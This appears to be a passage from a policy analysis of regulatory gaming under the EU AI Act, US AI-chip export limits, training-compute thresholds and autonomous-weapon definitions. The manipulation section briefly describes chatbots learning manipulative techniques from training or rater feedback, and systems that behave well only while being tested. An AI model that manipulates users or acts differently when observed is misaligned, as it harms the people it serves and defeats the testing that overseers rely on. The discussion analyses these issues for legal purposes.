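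The text version is lawful only if the Commission is right that the prohibition covers only systems that use biometric data, a condition the prohibition's wording does not mention. The Commission takes the condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" to keep the two consistent. A court could decide that lawmakers left it out of the prohibition on purpose, in which case the text version would be banned.

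Redesigning the software to score customers instead of the people the ban protects can make it compliant. The Commission suggests that a call centre might use such software to help agents cope with angry callers. But a supervisor could also use these scores to rate the agents who took the calls. Customers may dislike being monitored too, but lawmakers limited this ban to work and education because of the imbalance of power there.

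The Commission's examples of lawful fatigue detection are pilots and drivers, whose tiredness can kill, but nothing in the definition limits it to those jobs. Employers may not normally measure boredom. A slow, flat voice might indicate either fatigue or boredom, so a seller could rename a boredom score as a fatigue score and leave the product almost unchanged.

Claiming a safety purpose would not help the call centre. The Commission rules out general monitoring of stress and systems that detect burnout or depression. An employer may measure stress where it creates a specific danger, such as around hazardous machines or chemicals, but may not then use the data to assess performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. These conditions make the safety exception much harder to exploit than the mine treaty's exception for anti-handling devices.

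The exception for training appears only in the guidelines, not in Article 5. It applies only if the employer keeps the scores from anyone who makes decisions about the agent's job.

Another version of the software could report only how often an agent raised their voice and leave the supervisor to conclude that the agent was angry. The Commission treats a raised voice, like a smile, as an expression that a system may detect as long as the system does not infer an emotion from it. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its presenters smile. The prohibition on biometric sorting has a similar gap. A system may not deduce people's race from their voices, but the Commission says the prohibition does not cover sorting people by skin colour.

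### Manipulation and "significant harm"

The prohibition on manipulation covers subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. "Objective" sets a design test and "effect" adds a function test, so a company cannot avoid the ban by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The mine treaty's definition has no equivalent of "effect".

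According to the European Commission, the ban can apply even when no human intended the manipulation. A chatbot may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who train it give higher ratings to responses that use them. This is a very broad reading of the word "purposefully" in the ban. The Commission does exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions, and it generally excludes false statements that a chatbot makes by accident. But a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely.

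The harm condition narrows the prohibition considerably. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that sets out to manipulate people but is likely to do them only minor harm does not break Article 5.

Suppose a shopping assistant misleads a million customers into spending €5 more each. Together they lose €5 million, but no single customer loses much. The text also mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator might add the losses together, while the company would argue that each loss is too small to count. EU consumer law might be easier to use, because it forbids misleading practices likely to change what consumers buy, and the Commission's account of it mentions no requirement of significant harm.

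The harm condition is reasonable, since without it a prohibition with such large fines might cover much ordinary advertising. But it also makes this part of the list less of a bright line, because somebody has to decide in each case how much harm is significant.

### Crime prediction and "solely"

Police and others may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The preamble gives examples of such characteristics, such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. "Solely" could exempt even more than "primarily" did in the 1996 mine protocol, because a system that relies almost entirely on profiling might fall outside the ban if it also uses one other piece of information.

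A police force could, for instance, add an old complaint from a neighbour to a score that otherwise depends on age, address and type of car. The European Commission anticipates this and says any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take the system outside the prohibition. This requirement works like an anti-avoidance clause, but it appears only in the non-binding guidelines, and someone still has to judge what is substantial.

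Judging by the Commission's examples, the prohibition probably covers a tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. It does not cover a tool that helps a judge decide on pretrial detention for a person accused of a serious crime, because the judge is assessing a particular accusation and the tool is therefore not pure profiling. This is true even if the tool's data include income and employment as well as criminal history, so a defendant may still get a worse score for being poor.

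Police can also predict where crimes will happen instead of who will commit them. A map of likely burglaries is outside the ban because it doesn't label individuals, though it may still affect people in heavily patrolled areas. If the system uses a neighbourhood's score to rate a particular resident, the ban applies. Predictions about companies are normally outside the ban, as are predictions of administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. A state cannot avoid the ban just by renaming a crime, because the EU court considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the national label.

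### Live facial recognition and "real-time"

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Article 5 forbids its "real-time" use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
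- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety;
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police use of live recognition must be strictly necessary, and a national law must authorise it. The police may not use it to identify a shoplifter.

The Act defines "real-time" as capturing biometric data, comparing it and identifying the person without "a significant delay". The definition also includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", so police cannot escape the prohibition by adding a brief pause. The Act does not specify how long a significant delay is. The European Commission says that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Scanning everyone who enters a concert is therefore real-time use. If police film the entrance and search the footage after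 the concert to find the person responsible for an incident, the prohibition does not apply.

The wording covers a delay of a few seconds, but not police who wait until the crowd has gone home. Waiting would ruin a search for someone about to attack the crowd, but would hardly affect a plan to fine everyone who attended. In the model of gaming above, the redesign cost *r* is close to zero for police who only want names. Yet one reason for the prohibition was that constant surveillance can deter people from attending demonstrations, and expecting a fine the following week may deter them too.

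### Hungary's law as a test

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed amendments that effectively banned LGBTQ+ demonstrations, including Budapest Pride, and made attending one an infraction. eucrim's *Hungary* puts the fine at up to €500. The amendments also allowed facial recognition in proceedings for any infraction, including jaywalking. Before then, the authorities could use it only for infractions punishable by detention.

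According to EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis from a network of digital-rights groups, the police would rely on an "automatic comparison", in which they connect directly to a national system and send it a still image of a face. The system compares the face with a database drawn from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of them may be the suspect. The ordinary procedure takes longer because two experts must independently confirm a match.

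A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the legality of Hungary's plan under the AI Act would depend on whether the police used the software in real time or afterwards. EDRi argued that the system should count as real-time because the police could take an image from footage of a march and identify someone almost at once. It added that nothing in the Hungarian law required them to wait until the march was over. EDRi said its assumptions about police practice were unconfirmed and that it had filed a freedom of information request.

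Its argument is convincing for a comparison made while the march is still passing, because an officer who chooses among five faces adds only a short delay, which the Act's wording covers. The argument is weaker against Hungary's law itself, because Article 5 prohibits the use of live identification, and the law only leaves room for that use. If the police wait until evening to compare faces, the prohibition probably does not apply, and the law would have survived a clause written to prevent almost this kind of avoidance.

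Another dispute was whether attending a banned march fell under Article 5. The article covers identification for law enforcement, which the Act defines by reference to "criminal offences" and threats to public security, and Hungary classed attendance as an infraction. EDRi answered that Hungary's own data law treats processing data on infractions as law enforcement, and that European courts have treated minor offences connected with public assemblies as criminal. Organising a banned march was in any case a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and cameras used to find organisers would also record everyone else. This part of EDRi's case seems strong, and none of the three exceptions fits a person whose only offence was to attend.

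Campaign groups asked the European Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*. Campaigners warned in EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* that other governments might follow Hungary if the Commission did nothing. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reported that the Commission was examining the plan. The groups also wanted interim measures, but the American digital-rights group EFF wrote that the Commission had not yet responded.

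### The two prohibitions added in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two entries to Article 5. They have applied since 2 December 2026.

Point (ba) covers an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing the "intimate parts" of an "identifiable natural person", or such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies unless that person has given consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) covers a system that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, "except where a 'without right' defence applies under national law". That exception protects, for example, police investigations and authorised safety testing.

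According to the preamble, the additions respond to the widespread use of such systems, including "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal contained neither prohibition, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents national governments, proposed them in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar ban on non-consensual intimate content. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported a provisional deal on 8 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

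The prohibitions became law about four months after the Council proposed them, and took effect five months later. Lawmakers could move quickly because they were already working on the Omnibus to simplify other parts of the Act. It also helped that few governments or companies would have wanted to defend nudification apps.

The European Union also drafted the new wording more carefully than the original list. A company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material. It also may not sell a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The company must expect people to try to get around the safeguards and must correct misuse that it observes or learns about. A user breaks the prohibition only by using a system for the purpose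 of making the material.

Advertising a general-purpose image generator for holiday pictures therefore does not exempt it from the ban. Zambia's law on mines has a similar effect through the words "can be detonated by", but the EU's version has limits that Zambia's lacks. The word "reproducible" excludes freak results. The limits also require regulators to decide which safeguards are adequate and how much technical modification is significant. These questions matter most for models that anyone can download and alter.

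The prohibition on intimate material leaves out several things:

- images of people whom nobody can identify;
- cartoonish or physically impossible bodies;
- realistic images of partial nudity that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity;
- changes to an existing intimate image that do not make it more revealing or more explicit, such as a new background.

One obvious way to evade the ban is to redesign an app so that it shows a real person in revealing underwear, rather than nude, without their consent. The victim may feel almost as humiliated, although other laws may offer a remedy. A seller might also add a box for users to tick to confirm that the person pictured has consented, but this would probably fail because the preamble calls for reliable means of collecting and demonstrating consent.

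### Review, other duties and enforcement

Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing. The Commission alone can add to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, but changing the prohibitions in Article 5 requires Parliament and the Council to pass a new law. The 2026 additions show that they can do this quickly. Those additions came from the Council and Parliament rather than from a Commission proposal, so the annual review may matter less than whether a suitable bill is available.

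A system that escapes a prohibition often falls into the high-risk category, which includes emotion recognition outside work and education, and facial recognition that is not done in real time. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. In the call-centre example, software that scores customers' voices would have to meet these requirements. Software that reads agents' chat messages would not count as emotion recognition, but it might still be high-risk if the employer used it to manage staff.

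These duties do not yet apply. For the uses discussed here, the Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that redesigns its product today to avoid a prohibition therefore has an incentive to start selling it before the deadline. The delay also covers the extra safeguards for retrospective facial recognition, so police who wait for a crowd to disperse avoid the prohibition and do not yet face the duties meant to replace it.

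Data protection law requires a legal basis for processing personal data, even with a system that Article 5 permits. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped to write the AI Act, told Euronews that using facial recognition at the march would clearly breach the General Data Protection Regulation, whether or not it breached the Act. The European Commission also considers untargeted scraping of faces unlawful under data protection rules. This matters for databases built before February 2025, because Article 5 covers them only if their owners use AI to add more scraped faces.

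National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5, and governments had to designate them by 2 August 2025. There have been delays in setting them up, according to the preamble to the Omnibus. Each government decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so Hungary could have exempted its police from fines. In such a case, the more realistic remedies are a court challenge or proceedings by the European Commission, which is why the campaign groups wrote to the Commission.

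The Omnibus gives more power to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office now has sole responsibility for systems whose makers also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI built into very large online platforms. It can inspect company premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. It must also publish its decisions on breaches. A national authority would usually remain responsible for a small nudification app built on somebody else's model.

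### Too narrow and too vague

Campaigners complain that the list is too narrow. Shortly before the Pride march planned for June 2025, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) announced a petition by several groups for a full ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Under the European Commission's guidelines, border crossings do not count as publicly accessible spaces, so the ban on live identification does not protect people there. The guidelines also allow an authority to use data on people's behaviour in refugee camps to decide on resettlement, provided the data are relevant and the treatment is fair.

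Companies have grounds to complain that they cannot tell what the list forbids. The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", "purposefully manipulative techniques" or "deceptive techniques", or specify how long a "significant delay" is. The European Commission says that applying Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. Companies therefore have less certainty than the word "prohibited" suggests, even though they face fines of 7 per cent of their turnover.

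Under the guidelines, scraping the faces of one group after another counts as untargeted if the result is the same as scraping everyone at once. This reading would stop a company from splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts, but a court could disagree with it. Guidance that closes one gap may also make the others easier for companies to find.

A more precise definition would not always make evasion harder. If the Act defined a significant delay as ten minutes, police could wait eleven. A full ban on facial recognition in public spaces would answer both complaints about the delay, since nobody would have to measure it. But it would stop police from searching the concert footage for an attacker, which lawmakers chose to permit.

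## Chip export limits and training-compute thresholds

The United States limits exports of AI chips based on their speed. The European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers of AI models based on how much computing was used to train them. These thresholds are proxies for what an AI system can do, and none of them forbids a use. An American exporter needs a licence to sell China a chip above the limit, whatever the buyer plans to use it for. A developer who trains a model above the limit has to assess its risks and report incidents, but may normally still release it.

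A company that sells a chip just under a published limit breaks no rule, and officials should expect such sales. The company games the limit only if the buyer still gets much of the capability that the government wanted to withhold. A chip limit is also less directly tied to harm than the limit proposed for anti-vehicle mines. That proposal set a 150-kilogram floor for the force needed to set off a mine, whereas a fast chip becomes dangerous only after someone has combined it with many others, trained a model and put the model to military use. But a single American agency can rewrite a chip limit, while the mine treaty's parties would have had to agree on any floor.

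### The 2022 limit and the chips below it

The US Commerce Department set its first limit on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, which licenses exports, wanted to keep advanced computing from China's military, weapons designers and surveillance agencies. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions together:

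- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more;
- it scored 4,800 or more for processing, which meant its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on.

The transfer rate mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Officials would review most applications to export to China under a "presumption of denial".

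Nvidia's A100 had a processing score of 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so officials had evidently set the limit to cover it. Nvidia's newer H100 was far above the limit. Nvidia revealed the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023. These were versions of the A100 and H100 with the same processing scores but a transfer rate of only 400 gigabytes a second. The limit also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock that the buyer could undo would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

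The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that good engineers could work around the slower link. According to its December 2024 technical report, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using 2.79 million chip-hours. It reserved part of each chip for communication and overlapped data transfer with calculation. V3 rivalled leading American models on many tests, and DeepSeek also served it to customers on H800s.

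### Total processing performance and performance density

By October 2023 the bureau had concluded that chips outside its limit offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the transfer rate, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the measure around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two other numbers. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

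TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet is 2 × MacTOPS. The bureau wrote out the formula because companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate the 2022 score.

The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. A chip with a TPP of 1,700 is far below the 4,800 threshold, but if it measures only 200 square millimetres, its density is 8.5, which is above the density limit.

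| What an exporter of data-centre chips to China had to do | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Get a licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notify the bureau, which could object | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notify the bureau, which could object | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Neither | Anything else | Anything else |

Press reports described Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, within a month. Its published speed is 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both give the same result:

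296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 therefore fell 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for a chip with its TPP. Because the chip was under both limits, Nvidia did not even have to notify the bureau.

The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with many of its processing units switched off, and the density formula counts the whole area, including the idle parts. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance into 740 square millimetres or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and the company would have had to give notice.

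### What the score missed

| Chip | TPP | Transfer between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 limit? | Licence under 2023 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

Neither limit measured memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Bandwidth matters most for running a finished model. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can generate at most 57 tokens a second for a single user (4,000 ÷ 70), while an H100 can generate 48. The H20 is therefore 19 per cent faster at this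 task, even though its score is 15 per cent of the H100's. Its advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them and processing speed matters more.

The 2023 limit worked much better for training than the first one. The A800 had kept all of the A100's processing performance, whereas a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. So the H20 was close to a compliant redesign for training models and an evasive one for running them. Running models became more valuable as developers found that models solve harder problems when they write out long chains of reasoning first. Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their H20 orders to run DeepSeek's models. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025.

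### Licences in 2025 and 2026

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, transfer rate or a combination of the two. The government thus closed the gap without publishing a threshold that another chip could be designed to stay below. But Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government reversed the decision three months later. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

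On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

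The bureau finally added memory bandwidth to the test, but did so while relaxing the limits. It again set the limits to fit particular products, naming the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 based on AMD's published speed.

The conditions attached to these licences protect against redesign better than the numerical limits do. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the policy appeared. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, whereas the earlier limits relied on the manufacturer's own brochure.

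Few chips reached China at first. By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

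By then Beijing's decisions mattered as much as Washington's. China allowed the first deliveries in August under its own import licences, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them.

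### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing from a data centre in another country, which requires no redesign. A commenter on the 2022 limit pointed this out to the bureau, which replied in October 2023 that it was "also concerned". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

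The bureau finally issued a rule on 19 November 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms and is under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the export limits through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a chip will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that data centres already above that level have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,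 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

Twelve million TPP equals about 757 H200s. At the H800's speed, that many chips would take about five months to do the computing that DeepSeek used for V3. The bureau anticipated splitting, so it counts data centres that operate as one system together. A customer could perhaps still rent from several unconnected companies. That would be of little use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model. The limit therefore restricts training more than running, as with the H20.

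### The lag between limit, redesign and repair

| Gap | Limit set | Gap in public view | Repair | Limit to gap | Gap to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800: slower transfer | October 2022 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 1 month | 11 months |
| H800: slower transfer | October 2022 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months | 7 months |
| H20: low TPP, fast memory | October 2023 | November 2023 | April 2025, reversed in July | Under 1 month | 17 months |
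| Renting abroad | October 2022 | October 2023, when the bureau acknowledged it | November 2026 | Existed from the start | 37 months |

The redesign times are rough because public announcements come after the engineering work. The government had also warned Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed licences for the A100 and H100, and the A800 took between two and three months from that warning. The H20 appeared in the press well before Nvidia shipped it in volume, so Chinese buyers could get it for less than the full 17 months.

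Nvidia found ways under the limits much faster than the government closed them. For about 28 of the 30 months from October 2022 to April 2025, it had a chip for China on sale or in preparation that fell below the limit then in force. Renting chips took longest to fix, although it required no new product and the Bureau of Industry and Security had known about it for years. This suggests the delay came mostly from politics and the difficulty of regulating a service, and less from engineering.

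### Thresholds for training

Training-compute laws set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26. The table gives the New York text that the legislature passed in June 2025. Before signing it that December, the governor agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

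| | EU | California | New York, June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26, costing over $100 million |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Publish information on the model, report incidents; more above $500 million in revenue | Keep a safety plan, report incidents, withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
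| Distillation | Counts computing used to generate training data | Not mentioned | Covers models distilled from a frontier model at a cost over $5 million |
| Fine-tuning | Counts it | Counts it together with the original training | Not separately mentioned |
| Computing while the model runs | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature, with yearly official advice from 2027 | The legislature |

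From the start, the compute thresholds were only loosely linked to what a model can do. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, which competed with the best models in the world in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

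Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 worked examples, then fine-tuned several smaller models on them, including a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fine-tuned version of that model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If each example was 5,000 tokens long and was used twice in training, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba had used to train the original.

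None of the three thresholds would have covered that model, which stays below 10^25 even when the original training is counted. New York's clause applies only if the stronger model is above 10^26, and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, was far below that. The clause is well suited to stopping a company from distilling its own largest model to escape the law, but it does not help with a strong model that took little computing to train.

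The EU and California differ on when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on legal duties for it. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A small change that removes a model's safeguards would fall far below that threshold. California's law adds the computing used for the original training to that used for the modification, so on a literal reading even a small change to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations produces another regulated model. This covers the small changes that the EU threshold misses, but it may burden a small company that has barely altered the model, although the heaviest duties apply only to large companies.

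None of the three thresholds counts computing at run time. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without raising its training total, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. The EU rules partly address this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

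Companies have less reason to game these laws than the chip limits. In the model of gaming above, a developer who complies keeps nearly all of an AI system's value, so *a* is close to *k* and even a cheap redesign gains the developer little. Under the chip limits, Nvidia stood to lose the whole sale. There is no well-documented case of a developer stopping just short of a training threshold, though one would be hard to spot because many companies do not publish how much compute they use for training.

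### The case for using a number

Compliance with a numerical limit on chips is easy to check. Anyone can multiply two figures from a datasheet and see that the H20 scores 2,368, whereas governments with anti-handling devices on their mines never had to release the data behind their claims. Outsiders cannot check a training-compute total so easily, but developers can estimate their own before they start training, which they could not do with a vague test of dangerous capability.

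A limit can also be worth having even if it only causes delay. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's success with H800s shows that the first limit was weak, but the company might have done better with unrestricted H100s. However, limits also encourage Chinese companies to develop and buy substitutes, and James reports that domestic chips had taken over much of the market by the time the H200 arrived.

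Officials can change a numerical limit as technology changes, and they need to, because better methods let capable models stay below a training threshold while cheaper computing pushes ordinary ones above it. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025. But numerical limits are also easy to loosen. For most of 2024 an exporter had to notify the American government about a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400, and since January 2026 it has been able to seek approval for one with almost nine times that TPP.

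The EU can designate models below its threshold, so a developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations cannot be sure of avoiding designation. This power makes the exact number less important, but it also removes some of the certainty that made a number attractive, and it depends on the Commission being willing to use it.

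## Defining autonomous weapons

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon does not have to use AI. It attacks when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The paper describes landmines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because a soldier who lays one chooses the place but not the victim. A mine's target profile may be no more than a weight above 10 kilograms.

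Article 36 made the same connection in 2012 and warned that lenient rules on anti-vehicle mines could set a precedent. Governments accept these mines in places civilians may enter, provided the military gain justifies the risk. Article 36 argued that the same reasoning would let an army deploy an armed machine that struck military and civilian vehicles at random, as long as commanders had judged the whole deployment proportionate. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* finds a more hopeful precedent in the 1997 mine treaty, which distinguishes victim-activated mines from command-detonated ones by whether a person controls the moment of attack.

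The parallel between landmines and autonomous weapons has limits. A mine stays where it is and can barely tell one target from another. A drone may have sensors good enough to keep it from attacking a bus, and an operator may be able to call it back, but it can also search for targets.

### Four definitions

Parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly in a group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva. The table compares the group's latest text with three other definitions.

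| Definition | What it covers | A system inside | A system just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2025 | Weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention | Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Javelin, a missile that homes in on a tank the soldier has chosen |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Patriot air defence in its automatic mode | AMRAAM, a missile that uses its own radar to find the aircraft a pilot has chosen |
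| China, 2022, for "unacceptable" systems | Weapons that are lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations | None known | Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them |
| Geneva experts, 2026 | Weapons capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operating them | Harpy | Arguably SMArt 155, when gunners fire it at a column of tanks they have spotted |

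The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen. It also excludes software that recommends targets to a person. If an officer approves a long list of these recommendations without checking them, the software has in practice selected the targets, but the weapons that carry out the strikes are still outside the definition.

The American directive regulates autonomous weapons, but American policy does not prohibit developing or using them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover the Army's XM204 if the Army classes it as a mine. The ICRC's definition does cover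 the XM204, which uses sensors to find a vehicle and then attacks it from above. A maker could therefore benefit from calling a weapon a mine under the directive, although the 1997 treaty gives makers a reason to avoid that word.

### Too narrow and too wide

China's list seems to mean that a weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable. If so, no known weapon qualifies, and a ban on the category would not require its supporters to give up any weapon they now have. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, attacks only radars and does not learn. An ordinary anti-personnel mine comes closer, lacking only the ability to learn. It is lethal and indiscriminate, and after a soldier has armed it, nobody controls it or can stop it from a distance.

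Britain once used a similarly demanding definition, which required an autonomous system to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". This let Britain say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, while it remained free to build machines that other governments would call autonomous.

The ICRC's definition would be too broad as the boundary of a ban. It covers the Phalanx and similar guns, which sailors rely on because people react too slowly to incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 6 kilometres to a ship in 20 seconds. The definition also covers every anti-vehicle mine. The ICRC can use a broad definition because its purpose is to identify which weapons need rules, and the ICRC proposes banning only some of them.

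### "Capable of" and "designed to"

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, covered a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. The
 phrase "functionally integrated" should stop a maker from splitting a weapon into one drone that finds targets and another that attacks them, then arguing that neither is autonomous.

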